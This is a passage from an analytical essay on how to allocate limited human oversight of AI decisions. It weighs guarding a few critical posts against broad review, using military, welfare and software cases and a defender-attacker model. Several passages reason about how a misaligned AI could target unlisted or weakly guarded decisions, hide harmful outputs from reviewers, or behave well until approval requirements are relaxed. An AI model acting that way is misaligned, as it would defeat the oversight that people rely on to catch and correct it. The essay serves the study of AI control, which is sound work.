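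The concentrated strategy could therefore reduce the danger from AI while raising the danger from people. In an earlier example, guarding the automating country's critical decisions prevented 12 units of expected harm from misaligned AI. If a successful coup would do 1,000 units of damage, and leaving a few people in charge of an automated force raised the chance of a successful coup by 1.2 percentage points, the added 12 units of expected harm would cancel that benefit. Nobody knows how much the strategy would actually change the probability of a coup.

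A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that someone who tries to seize power with AI would also make it very easy for a misaligned system to take power for itself. The plotter has to trust the AI to carry out the coup, and can't easily use other people to control it during the attempt. If so, measures that make coups harder also provide some protection against misaligned AI.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, sharing access to the most capable systems among several parties, and buying the AI for critical functions from several independent suppliers. An audit that could find a deliberately hidden loyalty might also find an aim that arose by accident in training. Using several suppliers would help contain a failure in one supplier's model, to the extent that the models don't share the same faults. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also want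 AI projects to set and enforce rules against misuse, which would give AI some of the role that reluctant soldiers have played.

### Petrov's decision in 1983

The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov is the usual example of why a human should stay at the critical point. According to the Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, satellites registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as a missile in flight on the night of 26 September 1983. Petrov judged the alert to be false and told headquarters that the system had malfunctioned.

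This is well established, but nobody can know whether war would have followed if he had confirmed the attack. His superiors would still have had to decide whether to retaliate, and Russia's mission to the United Nations later said that doing so required confirmation from several sources.

Petrov doubted the satellite alarm because he expected a real American attack to involve far more than the five missiles reported, and because ground radar showed nothing. He told the BBC in 2013 that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education. He believed that his colleagues, whom the army had taught to give and obey orders, would have passed the alarm on. If he was right, having a human in the post wasn't enough, because the outcome depended on who was on duty that night.

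He also had no authority to launch anything, and his job was only to report what was happening to his superiors. A country that kept humans only for the launch decision could automate a post like his, and the false alarm would then reach its leader without anyone having questioned it.

AI might prevent some false alarms. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to decide whether it is a missile, and systems that could recognise a faulty sensor. Agahi also warns that AI may miss the political and military context that shows whether a launch is a real threat. Another risk is that one model might combine satellite, radar and intelligence data into a single assessment. An officer who saw only that assessment would have nothing to compare it with, whereas Petrov could compare the satellites with the radar.

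### The Chinese ship and the Lavender list

A more recent case comes from the war between the United States and Iran. In September 2026 CNN reported that the American military had almost boarded a Chinese ship that spring because of a false intelligence report. An analyst at Special Operations Command had given a chatbot information about the ship's cargo, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, which retells CNN's story. The chatbot combined public sources with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to format this as a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the report more closely and found the mistake.

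The story relies on four unnamed sources. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. The claim that the mistake "almost started a war" is one source's opinion. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, adds that it isn't clear how the analyst used the AI or how the error came to light.

If the account is accurate, people at the critical point stopped the operation only just in time. The error entered through an ordinary analyst, whose job would probably not be on a list of critical roles. Because the chatbot's answer was then formatted as a normal report, it looked as if a trained person had checked it. Labelling the AI-generated claims might have prompted the closer look sooner. But intelligence experts told CNN that different parts of the government follow different standards, and that no single set of rules governs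 how they verify AI output (Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*).

Human approval allegedly failed as a safeguard in the use of Lavender, an Israeli targeting system. In 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported that the army had used Lavender early in the Gaza war to identify suspected members of Hamas, and that personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for its choices. The article relied on six unnamed intelligence officers. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that the person was male. The officers also said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

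The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources, and said analysts must examine each target independently. The military and the officers therefore agree that the system exists but disagree about how people used it. If the officers' account is right, automation bias was only part of the problem, because their superiors had decided that a quick check was enough.

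A third case shows how little outsiders may learn about such checks. On 28 February 2026, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to Agahi. Keating reports that outdated data was the likely cause. He writes that the school was one of 1,000 targets struck that day with the help of Maven, Palantir's command-and-control software. He adds that Maven's part in the error is still unknown. If one officer had reviewed all 1,000 targets in a day without a break, each target would have received less than a minute and a half. It is not clear from these accounts how many people reviewed the targets, or for how long.

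None of these cases involved a system known to have hidden aims, so they show only how people handle ordinary machine errors. Outdated records and misread cargo lists don't adapt to the people checking them, but a misaligned system might produce a false report that passes a second check.

People may also get worse at giving that second look. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue that working with AI erodes commanders' intuition, and that when people share the same models, fewer of them can see what the models miss. They argue from military theory rather than measurements, but experiments on automation bias make their argument plausible.

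### What the United States and China have said about nuclear weapons

The best-known international commitment to keeping humans in a critical role is a shared statement of intent, not a treaty, which makes it narrower than its reputation suggests. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the White House at the time, said in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, "I wouldn't call it an agreement." He still considers it a success, by the standards of talks with China, that the same sentence appeared in both governments' accounts of the meeting.

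The 2024 sentence also covers less than earlier American policy. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. That wording could cover a post like Petrov's, since his work was to inform such a decision. The 2024 sentence covers only the decision itself, so either country could fully automate its early warning and still comply. Chris McGuire, another former official, told ChinaTalk that AI will have to be present throughout nuclear command systems and will greatly help early warning, but that the decision to launch must stay with the president.

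Neither side can easily check whether the other is keeping its word. Help Net Security explains that inspectors under a Cold War treaty used neutron detectors to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one with an identical first stage. Inspectors have no comparable instrument for AI. Even if they could see a human at the console, they wouldn't know whether that person had the time and information to disagree with the machine.

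### How far the military case extends

An army that keeps humans in command could have one general whose machines carry out orders without question, or thousands of soldiers and officers who can each slow or refuse an order. Torges warns about the first kind of army. That argument supports keeping many people within a critical domain, or requiring several people at the top to agree, but gives little support to depending on one reliable commander.

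Keeping every soldier would be expensive, and a country that did so might lose a war against an automated opponent. It could instead keep human crews in the units that could seize its own capital and automate those that fight far from home. This would help against a coup, as long as the distant units couldn't reach the capital quickly.

Police forces, tax offices and welfare ministries also pass orders down a hierarchy, so the argument extends to them. If a minister unlawfully ordered the welfare ministry to stop paying benefits to a political opponent's supporters, human case workers could delay or leak the order, while software would carry it out. The harm would happen more slowly than in a military strike, and courts would have more time to reverse it.

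Unlike militaries, markets have no commander who gives orders to all the banks. Someone who captured one bank would control only its loans, and a customer it refused could try another. Containment is still useful where many firms rely on one payment network, cloud provider or AI model. These safeguards apply even less to culture, because an AI that gradually changes what people read and believe may never issue an order that anyone could authenticate or refuse.

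Force still deserves special attention, because whoever controls it can override the other protections. If a misaligned system controlled the army, it could ignore laws that require human loan officers or case workers. But human control of the army would not stop a misaligned system from gaining influence through banks, ministries and media without using force.

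## How much protection each strategy buys for its cost

People who guard weapons release can't spend the same hours checking loans or benefit claims. Comparing the strategies therefore requires estimating how much harm a person prevents in each post and what it costs to keep them there.

Keeping humans involved means paying wages, accepting delays and human mistakes, and also falling behind rivals that automate, as the human-staffed banks did in the earlier example.

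### Where the next hour prevents most harm

The basic rule is to spend each additional hour of human effort on the decision where it prevents the most expected harm, until the hours run out. The first hours spent on a decision usually prevent the most harm, so after a while another decision becomes the better use of time.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a government has 100 reviewer-years, where one reviewer-year is a person's full-time work for a year. Each year it makes 10 critical decisions, each with a possible loss of 1,000 units, and 10,000 ordinary ones, each with a possible loss of 1 unit. Every decision has a 2% chance of being harmful, so the expected harm before any review is 200 units in each group. Spending *h* reviewer-years on a decision catches a share 1 − e^(−*h*) of the harm, so one reviewer-year catches 63% and three catch 95%.

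An extra reviewer-year on a decision with a possible loss *L* prevents harm at the rate

0.02 × *L* × e^(−*h*)

At the start, this is 20 units for a critical decision and 0.02 for an ordinary one, so reviewers should stay on the critical decisions until e^(−*h*) has fallen to about a thousandth, which takes 6.9 years on each. The best split gives about 69 years to the critical decisions and 31 to the ordinary ones.

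The first 30 years spent on critical decisions prevent 190 units of harm, or 95% of the harm at those decisions. The next 39 prevent another 10, and the 31 years spent on ordinary decisions prevent only 0.6. Spending all 100 years on critical decisions would do almost as well as the best split, while spending them all on ordinary decisions would prevent only 2 units.

Seven reviewer-years within one year means seven people, so the concentrated strategy and shared authority cost about the same in wages. The seven could be one official with six advisers, or seven people who must all consent. Sharing authority also brings delay, wrongful refusals and the risk of deadlock, and it doesn't remove causes of failure that the seven people share. If something misleads all of them in a tenth of cases, they can't prevent more than 180 of the 200 units.

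### How the answer changes with the assumptions

The example understates how much harm reviewers can catch in ordinary decisions. The 31 reviewers have about five hours for each decision, and the formula implies that five hours with a loan file would catch only 0.3% of the harm. If ordinary decisions were instead a thousand times quicker to check, 1.7 hours would catch 63%. The best split would then be 50 years of review time for each group, which would prevent nearly all the harm in both.

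| Assumption about ordinary decisions | Best split, critical / ordinary | Harm prevented by the best split | All 100 years on critical decisions | All 100 years on ordinary decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of 1 each | 69 / 31 | 200 | 200 | 2 |
| Loss of 100 each | 23 / 77 | 333 | 200 | 199 |
| Loss of 1 each, a thousand times quicker to check | 50 / 50 | 397 | 200 | 200 |
| Loss of 1 each, one fault in all of them, and one catch stops it everywhere | 89 / 11 | 400 | 200 | 200 |

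The third row depends on having only 10,000 ordinary decisions. If the same total harm came from ten million quick ones, the best split would return to 69 and 31. Decisions should therefore be compared by the harm at stake per hour of checking, and a high-stakes decision that takes a year to understand may be no more worth checking than many small ones. The automating country, with 600 million decisions and two minutes for each, is much closer to the first row than to the third.

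In the second row, each ordinary loss is 100 because one model makes the same mistake everywhere, so a family that one office wrongly rejects can't get help from another. The critical share falls to about 23 years, so most of the people should go to the broad strategy. But even the best split prevents less than 2% of the expected harm, which is now 20,200 units.

The fourth row shows when checking a small sample of ordinary decisions can protect far more than its share of the budget suggests. It assumes a 2% chance that one fault affects all the ordinary decisions, and that anyone who catches it once can have the model withdrawn before the damage is done. If the checks are independent, the probability that *y* reviewer-years of checking all miss the fault is e^(−*y*), so 11 reviewer-years are plenty. This works only if the fault shows up in individual cases and an office acts on the report,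 and Robodebt's staff had no such office.

Suppose there is an eleventh critical decision that nobody listed, and it adds 20 units of expected harm that the plan does nothing to prevent. The government could take the 31 years from the ordinary decisions, spend 28 looking for missing critical ones and use three to guard any it finds. Finding and guarding the eleventh decision would prevent 19 units of expected harm, while taking the years from the ordinary decisions would add 0.6, so the search is worthwhile if it has more than about a 3% chance of finding the decision.

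Spreading reviewers evenly over the ordinary decisions would not solve this problem, because the unlisted decision would get five hours of review like the rest. The open-source maintainer who rejected the AI's code in July was useful because he was already doing that job for other reasons. For the broad strategy, keeping people who already do useful work is much cheaper than hiring new reviewers.

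### An adversary that picks its target

So far, we have assumed that harm strikes at random, but a misaligned AI might choose where to act. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) models a similar problem, in which a government divides its defences among several sites before a terrorist group decides where to strike. In the baseline case, guarding one site does not protect the others.

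An attacker who can see the defences picks the site with the highest expected payoff. The defender should therefore strengthen the most attractive site until the second is equally attractive, then strengthen both together, and so on down the list. Sites that never become one of the most attractive targets get no added protection. *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"* (Powell, 2009) shows that games of this kind always have a simple equilibrium, even when the two sides value the sites differently.

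In the 100-reviewer example this rule happens to give the same 69 years, because a critical decision becomes no more attractive to attack than an ordinary one when 1,000 × e^(−*h*) falls to 1. But the later years are now worth much more. After 30 years, an AI that attacks a critical decision can still expect to do 50 units of damage, and the next 39 years reduce that to 1.

The unlisted decision also matters far more when an AI targets it deliberately. Under random harm it added 20 units to a total of 400, but an AI that knows about it can do 1,000 units of damage there, as much as if the government had guarded nothing. Real systems will rarely be so well informed, and the OpenAI agents of 2026 moved to another target only after the first one failed. Still, a short list of guarded decisions works much better against accidents than against an opponent that can read the list.

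Powell also considers measures that protect every site at once, such as border controls and intelligence. For AI, the equivalents would be testing a model before release and being able to withdraw it everywhere. In the original example, 10 of the reviewer-years spent on ordinary decisions prevent about 0.2 units. If the same 10 people could make every harmful act just 1% less likely, they would prevent about 2 units and also cover decisions that nobody had listed.

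Adding protection to a weak site reduces the damage an attack there would do, but it may also show the attacker that the site is weak. *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (Powell, 2007) describes this tradeoff for a defender who knows which sites are weak and an attacker who does not. An AI that manages the ministry's staffing would see every decision to add protection. Moving some reviewers between posts at random, on a schedule drawn up without the AI, would reveal less.

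### What human review has cost in practice

The most detailed measurements come from software. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting) at a mid-sized company. In June 2025, its technology chief set a goal of doubling engineers' output with AI. The researchers estimated AI's effect by comparing the change in each developer's output after adopting it with the change among developers whose AI use stayed the same. The company reached its target after ten months.

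The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. If those shares apply to the same baseline, about nine times as many changes went through without human review as in early 2025. People wrote more commented reviews in total, but that number grew much more slowly than the number of pull requests.

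Where people did review AI-written changes, those changes took about 20% longer than comparable ones to go from first human review to acceptance. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that the company later reversed. This favors automation, but the reversal rate would not reflect slow damage or anything hidden on purpose. The company was unusually keen on AI and had no limit on its AI budget, so other firms may see smaller effects.

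In AI research, people still step in often because the agents need help. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that more than half of its agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. Fortune (2026) describes those hours as time the agents spent, while eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes them as the time a human would need. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents now complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but fail three quarters of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models.

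These interventions fix ordinary failures, so they don't measure protection against hidden aims, but they do affect what that protection costs. As long as agents get stuck, the company is already paying people to look at their work, so the chance to notice something odd costs little extra, as it did for the researchers who grew impatient with Astra. Once agents stop needing help, the company has to justify paying for that attention as a separate expense.

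People already have little time to check AI agents' work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour in OpenAI's research organisation. If an agent-workday is also eight hours, a researcher who did nothing but check agents would have about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work. OpenAI says people still set priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy systems, which is close to the concentrated strategy.

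*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a report on policing, raises a more basic objection. It argues that when AI takes over a person's analysis, an organisation can't have both the full saving and meaningful human judgement, because judgement takes the time and expertise that the AI was meant to free. This is right if someone must redo every analysis, but an organisation that redoes only a sample of cases, as the welfare ministry could, keeps most of the saving.

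### The price of speed

Bengio and colleagues call keeping a human in the loop "often impractical". Some decisions happen too fast, as in a chat service with millions of users, and in other cases human bias and mistakes make errors worse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends human decisions at set points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. It also recommends that developers relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. Relaxing them would save money, but it would also reward a misaligned system for behaving well until the checks were gone.

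The military version of the argument is about falling behind an enemy. Hill and Gerras (2026), who teach at the US Army War College, expect human approval to become a bottleneck once sensors and autonomous weapons produce decisions at machine speed. For example, if an AI proposes 40 actions an hour and an officer can judge only 30, then after six hours 60 are waiting, and the newest will wait two hours, by which time its target may have moved.

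Hill and Gerras predict that officers will improvise. They may approve recommendations in bundles, accept them without the required scrutiny, or change the system's settings without permission so that fewer decisions reach them. Each shortcut clears the queue and leaves a person nominally in charge. Hill and Gerras mostly reason from how people behave under pressure and have little data, but the software company is a civilian parallel. As the load on reviewers grew there, the typical reviewer's reviews with comments stayed at about three a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled.

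The time pressure may be greatest in computer security. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief cites a tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software weakness and the first attack that uses it. The average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker projects an average of an hour by the end of 2026 and a minute by 2028. A two-hour human review of a repair takes a twelfth of a one-day window but is twice as long as a one-hour window.

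The article describes human judgement as valuable in most defence work and doesn't argue for autonomy everywhere. Its argument is still a problem for the concentrated strategy, because security is one of the critical domains, and an AI that could install its own code in every system without review would have exactly the access a misaligned AI would seek. A partial answer is to let the AI take temporary steps immediately, such as disconnecting the vulnerable service, and have people review the permanent change. This interrupts the service to give people time for the review, so it won't work where the service is essential.

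Many decisions in critical roles are not this urgent. A laboratory can take weeks over a model release, and a finance ministry can take days over a large transfer. The delay humans add is therefore a strong reason to automate some decisions in combat and cyber defence, but a weak reason to automate other critical decisions.

### Which costs recur, and who pays them

| Cost | How often it falls | Who bears it first |
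|---|---|---|
| Stop controls, manual back-ups and training equipment | Mostly once, then upkeep | The developer or agency |
| Wages | Every year | Employers, then customers or taxpayers |
| Delay | Every decision | Whoever is waiting |
| Keeping reviewers skilled and alert | Every year | Employers and the reviewers themselves |
| Human mistakes where the AI is better | Every decision, and more as AI improves | The people whom the decision affects |
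| Lost ground to rivals | Builds up over time | Firms and countries that keep people in place |

Most of these costs recur, including the cost of keeping overseers skilled after they are hired. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the work of overseeing AI wears down the abilities it requires. They recommend training, rotation and regular practice, all of which an employer has to keep paying for. They also observe that the burden of oversight currently falls almost entirely on users, whom companies tell to check the output without giving them good means to do so.

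Human mistakes can do more harm than human control prevents. In the example, an ordinary decision carries 0.02 units of expected harm. If putting a person in charge adds a mistake that does one unit of harm in 3% of cases, the expected harm from mistakes is 0.03 units, which is more than the person could prevent even by catching every harmful act. The same mistakes would hardly matter for a critical decision, which carries 20 units of expected harm.

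Those who pay for oversight also receive only part of the benefit. Bengio and colleagues note that AI developers bear only some of the potential harm from the risks they create. Suppose a reviewer-year costs the equivalent of 0.1 units of harm. A government that counts all the harm would stop at about 53 reviewer-years on the critical decisions and hire nobody for the ordinary ones, where a reviewer-year prevents only 0.02 units. A company that expected to bear a tenth of the harm would stop at 30 reviewer-years on the critical decisions. It would still catch 95% of the harm there, so the loss from hiring fewer reviewers is modest in this case. The loss would be much larger if checking were less effective or more expensive.

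The broad strategy spreads its costs over millions of employers, each of which gains almost nothing from its own contribution. Without a law or a subsidy, most would have good reason to let others bear the cost. The concentrated strategy needs far fewer organizations to cooperate, though some of them, such as frontier laboratories, face the fiercest competition.

### What nobody has measured

The example depends on the chance that each decision is harmful, the damage it would do, and the share of harm that each hour of checking catches. Nobody has measured any of these for misaligned AI. Nobody knows how many critical decisions are missing from the list, either, or what share of the harm would move elsewhere.

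The catch rate is the largest gap in the evidence, because it could change the answer completely. If the AI were good at hiding what mattered, officials in critical roles might catch at most 5% of misaligned acts, however long they studied them. In that case, the best split would give those officials 39 years instead of 69, and total protection would fall from 200 units to 11. No published study appears to compare how often humans in critical roles and humans in ordinary roles would catch such acts.

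The closest measurement comes from a laboratory experiment with ordinary programming faults. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people built small programs with a coding agent. Some of the agent's code contained a planted fault that passed the automatic checks, and participants had been told that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of the 71 planted faults, or 39%. They rated their confidence four or five out of five in 79% of the cases they missed.

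Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of the difference is probably the time it took to make the repair, so the figures don't show that five more minutes would have caught the rest. Beginners fixed 17% of the faults and advanced programmers 57%, but these groups had only six and seven people respectively. Participants fixed half of the hidden faults that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only one of eleven when a correct task came in between. These numbers are tiny, but a visible failure may make people careful only briefly.

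Suppose one output in 1,000 were harmful, reviewers caught 39% of the harmful ones, and each check took eight minutes. Catching one harmful output would take about 340 hours of review. Harmful outputs could also be harder to find than the faults in the experiment, because a misaligned AI would be trying to hide them and because they would be much rarer. Participants in the experiment met a faulty program in four of their six tasks.

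Other research doesn't fill the gap. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most work on overseeing AI is either conceptual or uses artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. *ReplayRCA* (2026) comes closer to the measure the allocation rule requires. It scores supervisors of AI agents by the damage they prevent minus a penalty for interrupting, and counts false alarms on tasks that would have succeeded anyway. But it compares only AI supervisors, five of them, on 87 runs.

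Researchers could run a similar test with people. They could plant the same harmful acts among a few files that officials study for days and among thousands that case workers handle in minutes, then record the catches and false alarms per hour in each group. Someone would already have thought of these acts, so the result would probably overstate how often people would catch an AI that invents its own. But the test would at least show whether people catch more harmful acts per hour in critical roles than in ordinary ones, a question whose answer arguments for either strategy currently have to assume.
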